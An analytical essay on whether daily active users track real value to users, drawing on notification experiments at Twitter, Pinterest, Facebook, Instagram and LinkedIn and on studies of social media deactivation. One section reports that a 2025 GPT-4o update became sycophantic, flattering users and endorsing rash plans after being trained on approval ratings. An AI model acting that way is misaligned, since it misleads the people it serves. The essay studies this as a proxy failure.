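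Two long experiments support this. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, and the biggest effect came from dropping the rules against clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group. In both cases people eventually used the higher-quality version more, but a launch test typically runs for only one or two weeks, so it would have favoured the lower-quality one.

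Researchers at Meta have tried to turn the idea into a method. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, model a user's rate of visits at time t as a base rate μ plus a contribution from every earlier visit, made at time s:

a₁b₁e^(−b₁(t−s)) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂(t−s))

The first part is the pull of impulse and the second is the pull of usefulness. Each a is the expected number of further visits that one visit triggers, and each b is how fast that pull fades. The model assumes that impulse fades faster. Suppose the pull of a silly video halves every three hours and that of a good lesson halves every week. After a day, the video's pull is down to 1/256 of its original strength, while the lesson's is still at 91%. The timing of people's return visits can therefore distinguish impulse from usefulness, as Agarwal and colleagues prove under mild conditions.

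The paper tests the method only on synthetic data and leaves out long-term addiction. That omission matters for daily active users because a compulsion that lasted for months would look like lasting value in this model.

### Two sets of preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behaviour alone will refill the bowl, whether the guest loves chips or is hoping the host will move them out of reach.

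In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and the reflective self's preferences count as the true ones. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each item it still wants another with probability q, and while it is interested an item is worth v on average. Every item also takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". For someone who opens the app:

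Expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they went on to after they had had enough.

Suppose the language app adds a feed of short Spanish videos, with v = 2 and q = 0.8. A learner whose time is worth W = 1 wants five videos on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the videos get more moreish and nothing else changes. The last column covers a whole population with W spread evenly between 0 and 2.

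| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Net value per visit, if W = 1 | Share of all users who open the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 14 | 0 (stays away) | 36% |

Between the first row and the third, the average visit gets 80% longer and loses four-fifths of its value to this learner. The team can't detect the loss from the length of the visit, because visits would also have averaged nine videos if the team had instead made videos that held the learner's real interest for longer, raising q to 8/9 with no moreishness. The average visit would then have been worth 9.

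Some moreishness can benefit users. If the more tempting videos are also better, so that v = 2 + p, the value of a visit rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when visits average 6.2 videos. It then falls, reaching zero at an average of about 14.5 videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both examples the design with the longest visits leaves the user with no net value.

DAU tracks value to users better than visit length does here. As the videos get more moreish, people with better things to do stop opening the app, so DAU falls while visits lengthen. This is why Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking at the number of active users. For any one learner, though, DAU is a coarse measure of value. The learner with W = 1 opens the app every day whether a visit is worth 5 or 1, and then abruptly quits.

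DAU has this advantage only because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that videos embedded in other sites bypass that decision. Push notifications can do the same, and Agarwal and colleagues cite picking up the phone to check notifications as an example of an impulsive response.

Suppose that in this model p is 0.8 and the learner chooses to open the app five days a week, getting a total value of 5. Notifications then bring them in on the other two days, when they want no videos at all. On each of those days they watch an average of five videos, the first one and four more on impulse, and lose 5. Their contribution to DAU rises by 40%, while their weekly value falls from 5 to −5. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a team that raises DAU largely through notifications should trust it less than a team whose users come unprompted.

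### Paying people to stay away

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) measured the smallest payment each of 2,743 American Facebook users would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. Just before the 2018 midterm elections, they then paid a random subset to do so. According to Stanford Magazine's *What If You Unfriended Facebook*, the participants all spent at least 15 minutes a day on Facebook and were willing to leave it for a while, so the results may not apply to people who would have refused.

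People who deactivated Facebook spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also used Facebook less after the experiment, and the payment they would accept to deactivate again fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Habit probably explained part of the earlier, higher figure, but even the lower one implied that Facebook was worth a lot to its users.

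A larger study before the 2020 election found smaller effects. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who deactivated for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses at once (Reason, 2025).

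People may overuse an app that they would be sorry to lose, so in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested interventions milder than quitting altogether. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

One randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps now therefore seems to increase later use, which economists call habit formation.

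Another random group could set daily limits on their own phones, which in most cases they couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for limits suggests that some of their use didn't reflect what they wanted.

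The researchers combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary, puts the figure at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, which probably enlarged the effect. But reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate.

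DAU counts people, not minutes, so the 31% doesn't measure its error. Someone who cuts their use from two and a half hours a day to an hour and three-quarters is still one daily active user. The self-control problem in the experiment therefore mostly doesn't affect DAU, and a company can neither raise its DAU through the extra minutes nor detect them from it.

### Why money and mood disagree

*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, a 2026 working paper from the University of Chicago, gives a much more favourable estimate of the same platforms' value. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues offered a representative sample of users random payments to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram, and tracked their phone use. From the response they estimated consumer surplus, the amount by which a product is worth more to people than it costs them, at about $3.40 a day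 per user for Facebook and $2.10 for Instagram. The researchers worked for Meta in the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against the company, but Meta did not fund the paper.

The study also found that 39% of the time people took away from Facebook went to offline activities, and only 6% went to Instagram and Snapchat. Gaming apps gained more than any other kind of app. These shifts complicate every experiment that pays people to use an app less, because the result depends on what they do instead, such as having dinner with friends or playing a puzzle game.

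A surplus of more than $1,200 a year seems to conflict with the finding that people feel slightly better after leaving, partly because the two studies measure different things. Surplus is based on what people choose, so it includes the value implied by choices made on impulse or from habit. A well-being index is based on how people say they feel, so it leaves out other things they may care about, such as following the news or keeping in touch with a cousin abroad. Both results could be right. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may generate between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in surplus.

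An estimate of how much adverts bother users shows the weakness of inferring value from use. Meta has kept a random group of users free of adverts since 2013, and Goodman and colleagues found that adverts reduce use by only 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook. They compared this with the effect of payments and concluded that the adverts bother users about as much as a charge of $0.70 a day would. But if people dislike the adverts and keep scrolling anyway, this method will produce an estimate of harm close to zero. An app team that judges its notifications by DAU is also inferring value from use.

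Other people's choices can also keep someone on a platform. In a 2023 experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that users wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to deactivate Instagram, while their fellow students stayed on. Yet they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Fear of missing out explains part of the difference. Someone in that position opens the app every day but would prefer that it didn't exist. The students were judging highly social products, and a language app gives people less reason to fear being left out, unless it adds leaderboards and shared streaks.

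Most of these studies estimate consumer surplus, which is the value of the whole product, but a product team needs V, the value that a change adds. In the digital-addiction experiment, people gave up 39% of their use when paid $2.50 an hour to do so, which suggests they valued those hours at less than that at the time. An evening reminder mostly affects marginal visits like these. The app could be worth hundreds of dollars a year to a learner even if the extra visits from the reminder are worth nothing.

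### What people use and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how Twitter chose which posts to show. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users. One set was the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which predicts engagement, would have shown first. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

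Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological feed, and for political tweets they rated its choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running comparison in which users with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The algorithm therefore produced a large gain in use but only a tiny gain in users' ratings, with a drop for political tweets.

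Stated preferences for tweets are an imperfect measure of lasting value. The study by Milli and colleagues covered a single moment, its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and people may say they want worthier reading than they would enjoy. The study also found that a feed built from stated preferences would have shown people fewer tweets from their political opponents.

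In an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. The analysis measured reach rather than daily active users. Regression to the mean alone wouldn't make the top posts worse than average, so something about the posts that spread furthest seems to make them worse.

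The same comparison would be useful for a large set of product changes, using the effect of each on DAU and on users' well-being, but most changes have very small effects on well-being. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 after a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being from a group that had gone without the change for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such effects are typically below 0.05 standard deviations, so even a large firm will struggle to tell a change that helps people slightly from one that harms them slightly.

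### A ChatGPT update that people came back to

In April 2025 OpenAI had to choose between its usage figures and the judgement of its staff when deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

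OpenAI published its own account that May. During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results, which it later called the wrong decision. The New York Times reported in November 2025, from interviews with employees, that people in the A/B test had also been more likely to come back to the new version daily.

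Picking the candidate with the best test results may have led to a regressional Goodhart failure. Training on the ratings may have added a causal one, since it could teach the model to win approval in ways unrelated to good advice. A larger A/B test would not have helped with either, because people did prefer the flattering version.

One case can't show how often return rates mislead, especially since a failure this visible is much more likely to become public than a success. But the case does show that the worse of two versions can have higher daily returns even when people are free to leave, and that a few testers' unease can contain information that the main metric lacks.

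### Targets and defaults in court

Companies' use of DAU targets is public knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues list DAU as a typical goal for a team or a whole company. They also list the change in DAU relative to a holdout (a group of users who don't get the new features) as a typical goal for a team's work over six to twelve months. The legal dispute is about what companies did to reach such goals.

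Thousands of lawsuits allege that social media companies deliberately made their platforms addictive. In one of them, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a March 2026 decision found Meta and Google liable for doing so, as Allcott and colleagues note. The decision concerns the design of particular products, so it doesn't prove the claims in the other lawsuits, and it doesn't measure how much of a platform's daily use is worthless to its users.

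A lawsuit by Massachusetts against Meta quotes an internal document from 2021 about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. According to documents from 2022 in the same case, young users rarely change their settings, and surveys had found that they thought it "overwhelming to try and change their notification settings". If the same is true of the language app's users, the team can't infer that they want the evening reminder because most of them leave it on.

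## What notification experiments found

A notification that nobody wants can still raise today's DAU. Any harm comes later, when people stop noticing notifications, switch them off or delete the app. A few large platforms have run experiments long enough to measure part of that harm.

### How a push wears out

Twitter engineers O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Should I send this notification?* that a system that considers only the immediate response will send every notification it has, because there is always some chance that the user will open a notification if it is sent and none if it isn't.

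The harms are harder to measure because they appear late and in several ways. In the talk *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, Zhao, an engineer at the image-sharing site, mentions that people unsubscribe or delete the app, and that email providers such as Gmail may start to treat a heavy sender's messages as spam, so that even people who wanted the emails stop seeing them. The neighbourhood network Nextdoor expects too many notifications to drive away even its most interested users, so it limits how many it sends each person per week.

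People who keep notifications on may still learn to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues looked for this in Twitter's logs by comparing each user's open rate with that user's own usual rate. After opening several notifications in a row, people were more likely than usual to open the next one, and after ignoring several, they were less likely to. Some of this pattern may not be causal. For example, a user who opens notifications only at weekends will produce long runs of opened and ignored notifications, whatever Twitter sends.

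Each app's notifications also compete with those from every other app. In *Cutting the Cruft from the Toasts*, Murdock analysed billions of notifications on phones and computers over two months. The median user received five an hour and clicked on fewer than one in twenty pop-up notifications. The most prolific senders often had the lowest engagement, although that could be because their messages were duller. If people react by ignoring notifications in general, part of the harm from one app's reminders falls on other apps, where the first app's A/B tests will never detect it.

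An invented example shows how long the harm from extra reminders can stay hidden. Suppose 30% of the language app's users open it on a given day without a reminder. Among users who have notifications on, one reminder a day adds 10 percentage points, and 1% of them switch notifications off each month. Three reminders a day add 16 points, but 6% of these users switch notifications off each month.

| Months since the change | DAU with one reminder, as a share of users | DAU with three reminders |
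|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 39.9% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| 12 | 38.9% | 37.6% |
| 24 | 37.9% | 33.6% |

In a two-week test, three reminders would beat one by more than five points. One reminder takes the lead after about nine months and has brought in more total visits after about 21 months, so a team with a quarterly target would choose three.

### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

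The blog post *Analytics at Meta* (exde601e, 2023) quotes Facebook analysts' account of an experiment in which they sent some users only a few notifications. They chose the most relevant ones, such as those they predicted users would rate 5 out of 5 in a survey. Usage fell at first. The analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they continued the experiment for a year. Usage gradually recovered, and by the end the people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more than those with the normal number. The analysts think fewer disruptions led people to visit more of their own accord.

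*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on what companies have learned from long experiments, reports the same reversal for time spent. The passages in the blog post give the direction of the change but not its size. The trial also gave users both fewer and better notifications, so it can't show how much either change would have achieved alone.

Most tests last far less than a year. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, a change in how a social media platform ranks content can take around a month to reach half of its long-run effect on DAU. If the delayed effects of notifications approach their long-run level exponentially at that pace, a two-week test captures about 28% of them and a 33-day test about 53%. Facebook's users seem to have adjusted more slowly than that.

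A similar delay occurred when Bing once deliberately made its search results less relevant. At first, people put more effort into refining their queries to finish the same task, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

### Twitter's send limits

O'Brien and colleagues ran their trial for 33 days and kept each user on the same policy throughout. Twitter's existing system sent a notification only if the predicted chance of an open passed a threshold. Each of six types of user had its own threshold and daily limit.

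One alternative dropped the threshold and sent every notification up to the daily limit. The trial tested this with the usual limit and with limits one and two notifications higher.

The other alternative used reinforcement learning, in which a system works out which actions bring the most reward over time. Here the reward was the number of future opens, with later ones counting for less. Let A be the expected future opens if the system sends nothing now, B the expected number after the user opens this notification, and C the number after the user ignores it. If p is the chance of an open, sending is worthwhile when:

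p > (A − C) / (1 + B − C)

Suppose A is 10, B is 10.1 and C is 9.95. The system should then send only notifications that have more than about a 4.3% chance of being opened. If ignored notifications did no damage and opened ones built no trust, A, B and C would be equal, the threshold would be zero, and the system would send everything.

The damage done by an ignored notification is uncertain because the logs show only a correlation. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried treating 20%, 40% or 60% of that correlation as causal. The table gives changes relative to the existing system. Reachability is the number of users who have push notifications switched on.

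| Policy | Notifications sent | Open rate | DAU | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, usual limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% | +0.08% |
| Send everything, limit +1 | +22.1% | −14.4% | +0.46% | 0.00% |
| Send everything, limit +2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% | −0.08% |
| Learned policy, 20% causal, limit +2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% | +0.09% |
| Learned policy, 40% causal, usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% | +0.10% |
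| Learned policy, 60% causal, limit +1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% | +0.08% |

The changes in sends, open rate and DAU are all statistically significant, but none of the changes in reachability are. With the highest limit, Twitter sent a quarter more notifications and got only about 5.6% more opens, so the extra notifications were opened less than a quarter as often as ordinary ones. But they did raise DAU, and a team that judged the trial by DAU alone would have chosen the highest limit.

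Reachability fell slightly each time the limit rose. The total drop was 0.16 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since few people change this setting in a month. A real drop would matter a great deal. If everyone started out reachable and the loss continued at the same rate for a year, about 1.8% of users would have switched notifications off. The two higher limits together added only 0.09 points of DAU, and that gain would disappear if those users then visited just 5% less often. A 33-day trial is too short to rule this out or confirm it.

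The learned policy that treated 20% of the correlation as causal sent fewer notifications and still raised DAU by 0.20%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because this was the best of three versions and the result was only just significant. The two stricter versions lost DAU. They may have held back notifications that people wanted, or the loss may have been temporary, like the early dip that Facebook saw before usage recovered.

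Twitter also stopped using a single daily limit for everyone. According to Twitter's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume*, a high limit may get someone to log in often at first, but that person may become desensitised and log in less. The engineers therefore trained their models on two months of behaviour, and for some users chose the limit that maximised:

expected logins + α × chance of still being reachable at the end

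The weight α is the number of logins that Twitter would give up to keep one person reachable. Suppose a limit of five brings an expected 40 logins and a 97% chance of staying reachable, while a limit of three brings 39.5 logins and a 99% chance. The lower limit is better if α is above 25. The models had too little data on people who rarely used Twitter, so the engineers grouped these people and found a limit for each group by experiment. Together the two methods raised DAU by 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android phones, with no significant loss of reachability.

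### Pinterest and the price of an unsubscribe

Pinterest tried to measure the loss directly. It randomly assigned each user a weekly limit on notifications and recorded who unsubscribed, according to Yan's *Push Notifications*, a review of industry methods. The engineers then analysed the results by the limit each user was assigned rather than the number of notifications they received.

Using the number of notifications people received would have given a badly misleading answer. Suppose Pinterest assigns ten notifications a week to 1,000 people, and 50 of them unsubscribe after the third. Everyone who received three left and everyone who received ten stayed, so sending more appears to keep people subscribed. But the 50 people received only three because they left. The assigned number doesn't have this problem because it is drawn at random before anyone reacts.

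For each user and each weekly volume, Pinterest then estimated:

expected activity = P × L + (1 − P) × S

P is the chance that the user unsubscribes at that volume, L is how active they would be after unsubscribing, and S is how active they would be if they stayed subscribed. Activity is the number of active days in a week, and Pinterest measured L in the fifth week so that habits had time to settle. Suppose someone would be active 1.5 days a week after unsubscribing. At three notifications a week, they would be active 3.0 days if they stayed and have a 2% chance of unsubscribing, so their expected activity is 2.97 days. At eight a week, they would be active 3.05 days if they stayed, but the chance of unsubscribing rises to 8% and their expected activity falls to 2.93 days. The higher volume makes the remaining subscribers look more active but lowers activity overall.

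I suspect the formula still understates the loss from an unsubscribe. It compares one week with another, but someone who unsubscribes is usually gone for much longer, and the chance of leaving recurs every week.

Yan reports that Pinterest cut its notification volume by 6–24%, while click rates rose by 11–31% and measures of site engagement rose by 1–3%. Zhao reported in a talk that push notifications fell by 5%, while their click rate rose by 17% and DAU across the site rose by about 2%, a large gain for a cut in notifications.

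Pinterest's cut reduced emails to the most active users, who visited about as often as before. People who had been active on only one to three of the last 28 days got more emails, and their DAU rose. The result supports moving notifications to the users they affect.

Weekly budgets also fixed a flaw in Pinterest's testing. Under the old system, a team that added a new type of email usually increased the total number of emails too. If weekly use then rose, nobody could tell whether people liked the new emails or were just getting more of them. Zhao recommends sending the comparison group the same number of messages, drawn from the best existing ones. The language-app team could do the same with its hundred designs, so that no design wins just because it goes out more often.

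### From clicks to extra visits

Instagram used to choose notifications by their predicted chance of a click. Engineers at Meta, which owns Instagram, noticed that this sent many of the daily digests of friends' stories to people who used the app heavily and would have found the stories anyway. They replaced the click prediction with the notification's incremental effect:

chance of being active if Instagram sends it − chance of being active if Instagram drops it

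Suppose one user has a 40% chance of clicking on the digest but would be active 95% of the time with it and 94% without it. Another has only a 12% chance of clicking, but would be active 35% of the time with the digest and 25% without it. Choosing by predicted clicks would send the digest to the first user and raise their activity by one percentage point, while sending it to the second would raise theirs by ten. Clicks were a proxy for extra visits, but choosing people by predicted clicks also meant choosing people who would have visited anyway.

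Nobody can observe the same person with and without the same notification, so the engineers ran an experiment that dropped each eligible notification with a probability of 50%. They trained a neural network on the results to predict the digest's effect on each user's activity, a method called uplift modelling. Instagram then sent the digests with the largest predicted effects. To keep the volume steady when the predictions drifted, it converted each prediction to a percentile, so that a sending rate of 30% always meant the top 30%.

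The new system sent substantially fewer digests than the click model, and Meta saw no decline in engagement. But random dropping only compares a single send with a single drop, among people who otherwise get much the same notifications. If the overall volume is wearing people out, it affects both groups equally, and the model won't detect it. Measuring that effect requires keeping the same people on a lower volume for months, as Facebook did.

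Pinterest's early version of the idea needed no experiment. It multiplied the chance that a user would click a notification by the chance that they wouldn't have visited otherwise. Casual users, active on roughly 4 to 15 of the last 28 days, scored highest. Daily users scored low because they would visit anyway, and people who had stopped visiting scored low because they rarely clicked. The formula assumes that clicking and visiting unprompted are independent. Zhao says they are not, and that the formula scored very active users too low, so Pinterest moved to a model that predicts a user's activity at each notification volume.

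LinkedIn, the professional network, estimated the same kind of difference for the red number on its app icon. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, call it the delta effect. They model the chance that a user visits within t hours of the last notification or visit as:

1 − e^(−λt^a)

Here λ sets how soon people tend to come back, and a sets how their chance of returning changes as they stay away. Yuan and colleagues estimated a to be below 1, which means that the longer someone has stayed away, the less likely they are to return in the next hour.

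Suppose a is 0.5, and a new badge raises λ from 0.20 to 0.25. One hour after the last notification, a user has a 55% chance of visiting in the next 24 hours if LinkedIn sends nothing and a 71% chance if it sends a badge, a difference of 16 points. After 25 hours, the chance without a badge has fallen to 33%, so the difference is 38 points and a badge is more useful than it was earlier. Part of this increase comes from the model's assumption that every notification restarts the clock. The estimates also came from ordinary logs, in which no notifications were randomly dropped. LinkedIn's data also suggested that each extra badge has less effect than the one before, since people react to the first few and become indifferent to the rest.

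In a one-week A/B test, LinkedIn timed its less urgent notifications by this model. Compared with sending them immediately, this raised visits by 1.86% and the click rate by 2.51%. A cruder rule, which sent a notification only if the badge showed 0 or 1, also increased visits but lowered the click rate. Although a week is long enough to test timing, people might tire of it over a longer period.

### When a system overrates sending

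A later LinkedIn trial shows what can go wrong when software learns how often to send notifications. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained two systems on a week of past data. Both were rewarded for visits and clicks and penalised slightly for each notification.

The standard method estimates the long-run value of sending a notification and of not sending one, then assumes the system will always choose the option with the higher estimate. This reintroduces the optimiser's curse, which is worse in situations that are rare in the data. The second system added a penalty that lowers the estimates for actions the data doesn't support, which works somewhat like shrinkage.

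| Change from LinkedIn's existing system | Standard method | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Visits | No significant change | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

LinkedIn's standard system sent more notifications than the alternative but had fewer weekly users, whereas at Twitter sending more raised DAU. The LinkedIn systems also differed in whom they notified and when, so the difference in users can't be attributed to volume alone. Still, the result shows that more notifications can accompany less use even within an ordinary A/B test.

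### Better notifications at the same volume

A company can also raise DAU by improving what it sends. Duolingo chooses its reminders from a set of templates, and a template loses its effect on people who have just seen it. Yan describes how Duolingo's system lowers a template's score if the learner has seen it recently, by an amount that shrinks as days pass. The system also accounts for templates that only some people can receive. A message about keeping up a streak, for example, goes to learners who have one and may look effective because they are already keen. Duolingo therefore compares it with other messages sent to people who could have received it.

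The new system raised DAU by 0.5%, lessons completed by 0.4% and the retention of new users by 2%. Completing a lesson is closer to the goal than opening the app, so the lesson figure is a useful check. If all the extra lessons came from the extra daily users, those users each completed about four-fifths as many as ordinary users. The true ratio could be quite different because the figures are small and rounded, but some of the extra visits evidently included lessons.

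Instagram also penalises repetitive notifications. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that a model trained on clicks tends to keep selecting the same friend or kind of post, which can feel like spam and lead people to switch notifications off. Instagram now multiplies a notification's score by a factor below 1 for each way it resembles a recent one. With penalties of 30% for the same author and 20% for the same product, a score of 0.10 falls to 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056. The change significantly reduced daily notifications and raised the click rate.

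*TIM* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2024) changed the timing of notifications on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, but not their number. The system predicted when each user was likely to click and sent more of that user's daily quota then. DAU rose by 0.1% compared with spreading the notifications evenly through the day. The rate at which people switched notifications off rose by 0.4%, which was far from significant. *HGenPush* (2026) reported that a better method of choosing which videos to put in Kuaishou's notifications raised DAU by 0.126% and time in the app by 0.095%.

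### Usage is still the yardstick

Nearly all of these trials measure success by some form of use. They provide good evidence that a notification's effect on DAU this week can differ from its effect next year, but much less evidence about whether the people who came back were better off. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that opening a notification "does not guarantee that the user is deriving value", and even a perfect forecast of DAU five years ahead would not show whether users benefit.

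Facebook's trial comes closest to closing this gap, because the company chose notifications by predicted survey ratings and its analysts reported that satisfaction rose along with use. This is encouraging for a patient team, since it suggests that long-run DAU may sometimes be a better proxy for value than short-run DAU. But this is one trial, and a company is more likely to publicise an experiment in which satisfaction and use both rose than one in which only one of them did.

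LinkedIn also counted the visits in which people interacted with their feed or looked at ten or more items. These rose by 1.78%, nearly as much as visits overall, and Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the new visits were of similar quality to the old ones. The result rules out a large number of extra visits from people who just cleared a badge and left. But a visit counts the same whether someone scrolls through ten posts on impulse or finds a job.

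Uplift modelling also raises doubt about the value of the extra visits, because it picks out people who would not have opened the app without a notification, and their visits are the ones most likely to be worth little to them. A lapsed learner may be grateful for the reminder, or may have had good reason to stay away. Either one counts as a full extra daily user, so the better the model gets at finding extra visits, the more it matters whether those visits benefit the users.

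Tracking how many users switch notifications off gives some protection, because switching them off is an active objection. But the switch-off rate is a weak signal in a short test, and many people who dislike a reminder never look for the setting.

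## How to detect drift

DAU has drifted from value to users if, as the team keeps optimising, the same rise in DAU brings less value than before. In the running example, each extra daily user counted has added, on average, as much value as 0.36 ordinary users. If that figure is only 0.1 for the newest changes, or for the changes with the largest DAU gains, the team's usual discount for a high DAU score is too small.

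To detect drift, the team has to measure value with something other than DAU, such as a survey, a Spanish test or a months-long trial. If it could do that for every change, it wouldn't need a proxy, but measuring some changes can show whether DAU is still a fair guide to the others.

### The surrogate paradox

People who open a language app every day probably learn more than people who open it once a month. Watching for that correlation to weaken is the easiest way to check for drift, but it is misleading because the correlation compares different people and doesn't show what a team's own changes do.

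*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug for a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. People with these heartbeats are more likely to die of heart disease, so researchers used the heartbeats as a surrogate, the medical term for a proxy. The drug reduced the irregular heartbeats and was approved, but later trials found that it significantly raised the risk of cardiac death.

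*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper showed that this can happen even when improving the surrogate causes the outcome to improve.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways a treatment can improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, and any of them could affect an app. The treatment may do direct harm that outweighs its benefit through the surrogate, as when a midnight reminder prompts one lesson but deprives the user of an hour's sleep. Something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. Keen learners open the app often and learn a lot, but a reminder doesn't make anyone keen. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate for some people and worsen the outcome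 for others. Suppose that, per million users, a reminder brings in 3,000 casual users who each get a tenth of an ordinary user's value, and drives away 1,000 keen learners who would each have got an ordinary user's value. DAU rises by 2,000 and total value falls by that of 700 ordinary users, even though everyone who opens the app benefits from doing so.

Because effects can differ between groups, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues calculate the risk separately for different kinds of patient. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for auditing proxies in A/B tests, also looks for user segments where a proxy fails.

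The paradox can also arise from an ordinary imperfect correlation. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a formula for normally distributed effects that average zero. If ρ is the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the goal, the chance that the two effects have the same sign is:

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

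At the app's correlation of 0.6, about three changes in ten move DAU and value in opposite directions. This is less likely when the gain in DAU is large, and a calculation like the one Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe gives the gain at which a loss of value becomes unlikely. For the app, the chance of a loss falls to 5% at a gain of about 11,000 users per million, which only one change in 70 reaches. The calculation assumes that the slope of value against DAU is the same at large gains as elsewhere, so it can't be used to rule out drift.

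Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, relax that assumption. They consider an old study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. They let the new study differ from the old one by a controlled amount and estimate how plausible the paradox is under that difference. For a product team, the old study could be a long trial with a survey and the new one an ordinary A/B test. The team would still have to judge how large a difference to allow.

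Statisticians have also found conditions, testable on data, that rule out the paradox for average effects, according to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026). A change that passes these tests could still harm some people even if it helps users on average.

### Slopes across past A/B tests

A better check uses the effects of changes instead of differences between people. Each past A/B test that measured both DAU and value gives one point on a plot of value gained against DAU gained. The slope of a line through the points is the average gain in value per extra daily user. The team fits one line to the tests with the largest DAU gains and another to the rest, and can also compare recent tests with older ones in the same way. A lower slope among the largest or latest gains is direct evidence of drift.

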